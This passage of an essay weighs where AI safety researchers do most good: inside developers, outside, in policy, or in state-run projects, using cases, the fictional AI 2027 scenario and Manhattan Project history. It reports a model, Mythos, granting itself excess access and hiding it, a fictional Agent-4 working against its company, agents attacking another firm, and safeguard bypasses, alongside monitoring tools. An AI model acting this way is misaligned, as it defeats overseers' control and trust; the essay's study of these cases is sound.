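The third case is activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in plain words. Researchers mentored by Evans in the MATS training programme published the method on 17 December 2025. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* reports that Anthropic built on it to examine Mythos, drawing on the document Anthropic published about the model in spring 2026. In one test, Mythos gave itself more access than it was supposed to have and then hid what it had done. The tool described the code Mythos used to hide this as "cleanup to avoid detection", but Mythos had written nothing of the kind in its chain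 of thought. These tools can produce false descriptions, so this one would need to be confirmed with other evidence.

| Outside work | Published | What a developer did with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | December 2023 | Google DeepMind planned to base safety arguments on it, December 2025 | 24 months, and still a plan |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | Anthropic used a remedy in training, November 2025 | 9 months |
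| Activation oracles | December 2025 | Anthropic used a version to test Mythos, spring 2026 | About 4 months |

If a six-month jump had begun on the day each of these came out, only activation oracles would have been in use before it ended. None would have been in use by the end of a one-month jump. These examples are successes, so the typical delay is probably longer, and many papers never reach a developer.

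The type of work seems to explain some of the difference. A small team can use activation oracles to examine a finished model without changing anything for its colleagues, while control affects everyone who uses AI agents inside the company. Personal connections probably helped too, because many of Evans's collaborators also worked with developers or later joined them. That makes fast adoption slightly weaker evidence for what complete outsiders can do.

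### Ten insiders and several hundred outsiders

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris argues that during the dangerous period, many more people who worry about AI catastrophe will be outside the careless company than inside it. He wants those outside to plan for exportable research, which another developer can easily adopt, so that the ten people inside can accomplish more.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety method takes four person-years to develop and one to install. Working alone, the ten insiders could complete two methods a year. If outsiders did all the development, the insiders could install ten a year. That would require 40 outsiders, or 160 if the company could use only one in four of their methods. The 2025 count of the field found about 500 technical safety researchers outside the developers, which would be enough.

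In the same example, outsiders also depend heavily on the ten insiders. If nobody inside wants the outsiders' methods, the company installs none of them, however good they are. Once there are enough outsiders, another one adds nothing, while an eleventh insider adds one method a year. Without outside research, that insider would add only a fifth of a method a year.

Shah's experience supports the objection that outside work goes unused. He told Wiblin that his team already has plenty of ideas and that the hard part is putting them into practice. A model like Gemini has to meet perhaps 100 requirements, such as speed, following instructions and handling many languages, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage any of them. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. If it allowed four a year, four installers would be enough in the example, and adding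 insiders or outsiders would not raise the number, though outsiders could make sure that the four changes were good ones.

He recommends that outsiders treat companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and explain exactly what the company needs to do and why it won't harm anything else the company cares about. A team could provide working code, measure how much computing power it uses, and test whether it makes a model slower or less capable. An insider might then be able to install the method in two months instead of twelve.

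The essay on activation oracles gives advice about choosing research. Evans looks for results clear enough to state in a sentence or two with few caveats, and his group tends to find problems that developers can't ignore. This works well for discoveries like emergent misalignment, but it may work less well for a solution to a problem the company doesn't believe it has.

Shah also thinks developers' own safety staff probably do more than anyone else on the technical side to determine how safe AI systems turn out. He runs such a team, and 80,000 Hours notes that he was speaking only for himself. Even so, his account is good evidence for joining a developer, especially for software engineers who enjoy implementing obvious improvements. It is weaker evidence for people whose main strength is new ideas.

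### Tests and standards that developers adopt

A developer can adopt a test faster than a training method because a test leaves the model unchanged. If outsiders finish the test before a jump in capabilities, the company's staff can run it on every new internal version without further help.

But tests become too easy as models improve. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Going from 12-hour tasks to 96-hour tasks takes three doublings, or about 16 months at that rate. If progress were ten times faster, it would take about seven weeks, and a test with no tasks longer than 96 hours would then be useless. Outsiders therefore need to include tasks that look far too hard today.

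Standards can also become outdated as expert opinion changes. Shah said that two or three years before the interview, many people wanted developers to add alignment research to a model's training data so that the model could later help with it. Now many would rather remove it, because it could teach the model to act like a malicious AI and show it how to evade safeguards. A company that had bound itself to including this material would be stuck with a policy that many experts now think is harmful. Shah would rather build up expert oversight than press for firm commitments.

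He has a good point about methods, but commitments about results should last longer. "Stop if the model gets past our monitoring" will still make sense when the monitoring has changed completely. A company that can revise its promises whenever the research changes can also do so when keeping them becomes expensive.

An agreement to share models can fail because of how it defines its terms. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a company called OpenBrain agrees to share its models with the UK's institute before deployment but defines deployment as external release. British officials therefore never see the internal models that are transforming OpenBrain's research. Outsiders can close this kind of gap before a jump in capabilities by getting the agreement to cover internal deployment.

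### The case for policy work

Rogero, who advises engineers against joining developers, thinks the most urgent and neglected work is in policy and technical governance, which means working out how rules on AI could be checked and enforced. He wants people to prepare concrete proposals for when lawmakers are ready to act. He reports that many policymakers are privately worried and that most Americans support regulating AI, and he argues that a crisis, real or perceived, can bring change quickly.

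Shah, who thinks more highly of company safety teams, gives a different reason to do this work. Ordinary alignment research is similar to capabilities research, so AI that speeds up one should speed up the other if the company spends computing power on alignment. Governance requires different skills, and people may not want AI to do it. If AI made technical research ten times as fast and left governance unchanged, a six-month jump would allow five years' worth of alignment research but only six months' worth of policy work. Speeding up governance is one of the two things Shah would work on if he had to change careers.

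New laws take time, though. California's whistleblower protections took effect 19 months after the open letter that asked companies for similar ones. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals ask for immediate regulation once they realise they can't catch up, but by then the president supports OpenBrain and it's too late. Someone who expects a one-month jump next year could reasonably conclude that no new law will be ready in time.

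Preparation can still shorten the process. In April 2008, US Treasury officials wrote a bank rescue plan called "Break the Glass". Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and the president signed a rescue law 18 days later. The final law differed from the plan, but officials had already thought through the main options. An emergency AI law would need the same kind of preparation, including a definition of the systems it covers, an agency to enforce it, and a way to check that a company has stopped.

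A banking crisis, however, is visible to everyone, while a jump in AI capabilities inside a developer might not be. A prepared law will help in time only if lawmakers get evidence they believe, which would have to come from insiders, embedded evaluators or an accident. Policy researchers can make this easier by writing down in advance what evidence should trigger the law.

Some company leaders are now asking for something similar. Clark reproduces a statement, signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others, which says that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Only governments can create that option for the whole industry, so policy work could achieve what no number of safety staff at one developer could. I would still not send everyone into policy, because a law does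 no good if nobody enforces it during a jump in capabilities.

### Outsiders who join late

*AI 2027* is the best-known account of a developer calling in outside researchers during a takeoff, though the developer, OpenBrain, does not do so readily. In spring 2027 the government requires security clearances at OpenBrain, and the company sidelines or fires some staff sympathetic to AI safety, partly because they might become whistleblowers. In September the remaining safety researchers find evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. They write a memo, and in October someone leaks it to the press.

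After a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to slow down. Only then does OpenBrain quickly vet "several dozen" outside alignment researchers and bring them in, multiplying its expertise by five. If that means 40 people, and expertise is proportional to the number of researchers, the company already had about ten safety researchers, the same number as in Shlegeris's essay.

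The enlarged team isolates frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each one the same questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other, and the experts notice, which gives the company enough evidence to shut the model down. Later, according to a passage quoted in *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, AI systems do most of the intellectual work, while people read and argue about experiment reports and safety cases. Late recruits would therefore need to be good at spotting weak arguments, which they can practise anywhere.

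This route depends on at least five events: the memo, the leak, the committee, the vote and the invitation. If each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about a third of the time. The vote would have been a tie if one person had changed sides. In the scenario's other ending, the project races ahead, and its writers based that ending on what seemed most plausible to them.

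The recruits can also be useful only if the vote to slow down comes first. By September, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If recruits needed a month to pass background checks and learn the company's systems, a project that hadn't slowed down would make about four years' worth of progress before they could start.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a small real example. One of its three investigators was Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who had helped develop AI control. The three could be useful within days partly because they were studying records of a past event, much as the fictional recruits question frozen copies. But OpenAI invited them only after its agents had attacked another company.

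*AI 2027* doesn't recommend the path it describes. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario by the same writers, has the United States and China agree on a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, as Rodriguez and Cox explain. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check their work. Researchers who already had that information could join a project much faster, or find its mistakes without joining.

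Until companies are that open, researchers who hope to join late can practise on the best open-weight models and agree with their employer on how quickly they could leave. A government institute could run background checks now and keep a list of people who have passed. If 40 researchers each lost two weeks to paperwork during a six-month jump, the project would lose more than a year and a half of expert work.

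## What changes if the government takes control or classifies the work

If the government took control of the leading developer, background checks could decide who works on its models, including people who already do, rather than only delaying outsiders who want to join late. Premise 3 of the case for working inside is that the company controls training runs, model weights, computing power and release decisions. A government could take over any of these, and researchers who had spent years earning their managers' trust would then need the trust of officials who had never met them.

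### A scale of state control

State control comes in degrees, and each one changes what a safety employee can do.

| Degree of control | Who decides on training | Who decides on release | What a safety employee may see | What a safety employee may say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The company | The company, after officials have tried the model | Whatever the company allows | Whatever the company allows |
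| Licensing in practice | The company | The company, once officials agree | The same, but perhaps not the officials' standards | The same, with more reason to avoid annoying officials |
| Partial classification | The company | The company and officials | Secret results and methods only with a clearance | Nothing secret, on pain of prosecution |
| State-directed consortium | A joint body in which officials have the last word | Officials | Whatever their clearance and assignment cover | Only what officials have reviewed |
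| Nationalisation | Officials | Officials | Whatever their clearance and assignment cover | Only what officials have reviewed |

Classification can accompany any of the other arrangements. For example, officials might keep their tests of a model secret while the company remains free to sell it. The consortium makes the biggest difference in a fast takeoff, because until then the company still chooses what to train and can keep using unreleased models in its own research.

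### Where the United States stood in 2026

Over ten days in June 2026, the United States went from voluntary testing to something close to licensing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, and agencies measure the models' hacking ability in a classified process. The order explicitly gives the government no power to require licences.

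A company that kept a model for its own research would never start the 30-day period. A test of hacking ability also would not show whether a model deceives its developer. Federal policy had shifted from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

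On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. The department ended the ban on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and the models returned the next day.

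On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts this and argues that the government's actions together amount to licensing. Just Security had argued that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. Both may be right, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its best products for 18 days will probably ask permission whether or not the law requires it.

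The administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Safety staff who can't read the framework won't know whether it would catch the dangers they worry about.

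Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more troubling for safety staff. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A Californian court had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld this one by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Safety researchers join a developer to influence how its models behave, and the appeals court has now treated that influence as a possible threat.

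The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies the same concern to every supplier, ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a developer's staff discovered after delivery that a model was misaligned, they would need officials' approval to repair or withdraw the government's copy. The government also wants the models of a company it distrusts. Breaking Defense reports that the memorandum allows a waiver for Claude Mythos, which the NSA uses.

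By the end of the year, the United States was in practice licensing the release of its strongest models and had classified parts of the testing. None of these actions gave officials control of a training run.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in 2024. In *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published that June, he predicted that the government would be running the effort to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so it is closer to a state-directed consortium than to nationalisation.

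Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for a single national project. Once China makes stealing model weights its top priority, he thinks, no private company will be able to protect them without help from the intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on securing a national project, similarly judges that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American companies. Aschenbrenner also thinks that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. Finally, he argues that competing companies will find it hard to give up part of their lead for safety, whereas a single project could delay a training run by three months if its alignment tests looked ambiguous.

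He isn't confident that the government would do this well, but he argues that it will step in anyway and that an early start would leave time to improve security and brief officials. He expects researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and energy forecasts had done well, but the companies hadn't merged as predicted, Congress hadn't provided the predicted trillions, and the government had loosened export controls instead of tightening them. Dubach also doubts the comparison with the atomic bomb, because states could control uranium and plutonium, while anyone who steals model weights can copy them endlessly. Aschenbrenner could answer that this makes early secrecy even more important.

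Dubach's cut-off came 12 days before the executive order. Events since then have moved slightly closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast, because officials now influence releases. There is still no merger, but his deadline runs to 2028.

Other critics dispute Aschenbrenner's assumptions. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thinks Aschenbrenner's case that such powerful AI will arrive by 2027 needs more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that he doesn't properly consider a pause, that he is too pessimistic about international cooperation, and that presenting AI as a contest for national survival is dangerous. That framing matters to safety staff because the leaders of a project created to beat China would find it hard to stop on their advice.

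The government might be able to create a centralized project without owning anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By taking most of the available chips for the project, the government could make frontier training impossible anywhere else. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

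### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether merging the companies would be a good idea. They find the answer very unclear, but their tentative best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good.

They compare one project with several on three counts:

- **Racing.** American companies would stop competing with each other, but China might speed up in response, and leaders who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it harder to pause.
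- **Security.** One project would be easier to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks.
- **Power.** A single project would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and it would be closely tied to one president.

The danger of concentrated power is the deciding factor for them. They doubt that any checks would constrain a project that had already become enormously powerful. They also argue that a merger is not inevitable, because governments can work through defence contracts or regulate several companies at once.

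The best reply appears in the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, the forum version of the essay. A commenter compares each new system to a ball drawn from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. If each project had an independent 10% chance of building a catastrophically misaligned system, one project would carry a 10% risk and three would carry:

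1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

One author answered that a single responsible company could improve everyone's odds by sharing a solution or by showing convincingly that standard training produces dangerous systems. To bring the total risk for three companies back down to 10%, sharing would have to cut each company's risk from 10% to about 3.5%. The commenter doubted that companies would give competitors anything valuable, but some sharing does happen. Anthropic published inoculation prompting in 2025, and any developer can use it in training.

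Forethought favors state leadership in some cases. *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first project to build such AI might grow into a world government, it would be better for democratic governments to lead it together under a temporary agreement than for a private company to lead it.

If there were a single project, safety researchers choosing a job would not have to guess which company will lead. But a researcher who resigned from it would have nowhere else to work on the strongest models, whereas Jan Leike could move to Anthropic when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024.

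### How clearances would filter the safety staff

If the project took 300 researchers and included safety staff at the 3.4% rate in Parmy Olson's count, it would have about ten safety staff, the same number as in Shlegeris's careless company. A project that valued safety could choose more, but several hundred people who now do safety work at developers would still be outside.

Researchers chosen by the government would need security clearances, and in early 2025 the American government took about eight months on average to grant one at the Top Secret level. A government agency or a contractor has to sponsor each applicant. If a six-month jump began on the day the sponsors sent in the forms, it would end two months before the average researcher could start. In a 12-month jump, the researcher would have four months left. Officials can grant interim access sooner, but they decide whose case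 is urgent enough.

Many researchers couldn't get a clearance, which normally requires American citizenship. There is no public count of the share of AI safety staff who are foreign nationals. The closest figures come from the think tank MacroPolo, which studied researchers at American institutions who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Only 37% had earned their first degree in the United States, and 38% had earned it in China. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, so these figures overstate the effect of a citizenship rule. But if a third of the project's ten safety staff were foreign nationals, the rule would leave six or seven.

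The export ban on Anthropic's models was an 18-day trial of such a rule. If AI had been progressing at 20 times its normal speed, as in Erdil's extreme case, a non-citizen safety researcher would have missed about a year's worth of normal progress.

Even with a clearance, a person can see a secret only if they need to know it. Safety researchers often can't say in advance what they need to know. For instance, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to read agents' messages before they could tell which ones mattered.

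Speaking out would become a crime instead of a breach of contract. Under the Espionage Act, people who disclose defence secrets face up to ten years in prison for each offence, and courts haven't let them argue that the disclosure served the public. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending one secret report to a news site. Coxon was free to post his warnings once he had left Anthropic. A cleared employee could still take a complaint involving classified information to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not to METR or the public.

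The duty of secrecy also continues after a person leaves the job. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without submitting it for review, even though the government didn't claim the book contained secrets.

Researchers who never sign such an agreement have far more protection. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that Congress would probably have to pass a law before the government could classify AI research done outside government, the way the Atomic Energy Act lets it classify nuclear research. They also think courts would accept a ban on publication only if the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. University safety researchers could therefore probably keep publishing even if insiders had to stop. Outsiders could still send exportable research into the project, but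 they would learn little about whether it worked.

### What scientists changed inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the best historical test of what worried experts can do inside a secret state programme. The physicist Leo Szilard had his greatest influence before the Army took over. In 1939 he drafted the letter from Albert Einstein that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In 1940 he withheld a paper showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. According to a history of classification cited by Mark and Scher, German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and spent the rest of the war trying to use scarce heavy water instead.

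Inside the project, scientists tried at least three ways of objecting.

| Objection | What the scientists wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos, late 1944 | To stop work, because Germany had given up its own bomb | The project continued, and Rotblat agreed not to tell colleagues his reasons |
| Franck Report by seven Chicago scientists, 11 June 1945 | A demonstration of the bomb before any attack on Japan | Five days later, a panel of senior scientists saw no acceptable alternative to military use |
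| Szilard's petition with 70 signatures, 17 July 1945 | No attack unless Japan had seen public surrender terms and refused them | It reached the War Department on 1 August, and Truman didn't see it before Hiroshima |

James Franck, who led the group behind the report, negotiated before he joined, as Carlsmith did at Anthropic. He agreed to join on the condition that he could one day put his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level of government. This got his report to Washington but didn't change the decision. Szilard's petition spent 15 of the last 20 days before Hiroshima on its way to the War Department. When he tried to publish it afterwards, the Army classified it.

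Insiders did better on technical safety. In 1944 Los Alamos sent the physicist Richard Feynman to the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Because of secrecy, workers there didn't know what they were handling and stored it in ways that risked a runaway nuclear reaction. By his own account, Feynman said Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger, and the Army agreed to tell them. Only someone with access to the secret work could have found the hazard.

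The Army also treated people differently according to how much it needed them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered a clearance for its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, over the objections of security officers. He also accepted Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen. But he saw Szilard as a troublemaker and drafted a letter asking for his internment, though Szilard was never interned. This suggests that a government in a hurry would relax its clearance rules for the best model builders first, and for safety researchers only if it thought the project would fail without them.

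The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on what the scientists objected to. Franck and Szilard opposed the use of a weapon that worked as intended, whereas safety researchers worry that an AI system won't do what its owners want. A general has good reason to listen to that warning, as Groves's officers listened to Feynman. But misalignment may be much harder to demonstrate than the risk in a tank of uranium, and stopping work would look like letting China win. The government would probably reject a warning that delayed the project by three months, as it rejected Franck's.

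The full-scale effort to build the atomic bomb lasted about 44 months, and the Franck Report came near the end of it. An AI project during a fast takeoff might be over before its scientists had organised a petition. Rotblat's departure didn't slow a project with thousands of scientists and engineers, and a resignation would matter even less in an automated project.

After the war, the scientists had more success. Because the bomb was no longer a secret, they could lobby openly against a bill that would have given the military strong control over atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that put a civilian commission in charge. The same law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, so the scientists won civilian control but not openness.

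### Whether insiders or officials would be better placed

A government project would need people who understood the companies' models, almost all of whom work there. This favours insiders, especially those who run monitoring or test models for deception, since the project couldn't easily replace them. Insiders known for public warnings have worse prospects. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pushes such staff aside, and Groves's treatment of Szilard on the Manhattan Project makes this plausible. A researcher who follows Carlsmith's example and publishes their doubts before joining guards against bias but may lose a place in the project.

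Government employees who already hold clearances have a head start, but they may work in the wrong office. Under the executive order, the NSA leads the assessment of models, while CAISI's parent agency is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult. A misalignment expert at CAISI might have a clearance and still be denied access for lack of a "need to know." British officials could also be shut out, although Aschenbrenner wants Britain included under something like the wartime pact that joined the British and American atomic bomb projects.

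An example with invented numbers shows how much this should affect a choice of job. If the state doesn't take control, a safety researcher is worth 1 at the developer and 0.3 in government. If it does, a place in the project is worth 1, and the researcher at the developer has a 30% chance of getting one, while the researcher in government has a 60% chance. A researcher at the developer who already has a security clearance also has a 60% chance.

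| Chance that the state takes control | Insider | Official | Insider with a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On these assumptions, the official does better than the ordinary insider only if the state is more than 70% likely to take control, and never does better than an insider with a clearance. The prospect of state control therefore gives researchers little reason to leave a developer, but good reason to get a clearance while there is time.

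Safety researchers have some routes into classified work. The NSA has an arrangement with Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help evaluate and protect commercial models, according to the *Small Wars Journal* (2026). NSPM-11 allows agencies to help companies vet their staff, and tells officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The *Small Wars Journal* calls the reserve untested and lists clearance delays among its practical problems. Safety researchers who joined now might finish vetting before a takeoff in 2027 or 2028.

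Safety researchers inside a government project would also need a way to be heard. Hastings-Woodhouse wants any such project to have a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just pass them on, with a representative who keeps complainants anonymous. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and Congress would create an expert board with legal power to block new training runs. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, the system American agencies use to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Congress and the agencies would have to set up these protections before the project began, because its leaders would have little reason to accept new limits once a takeoff was under way.
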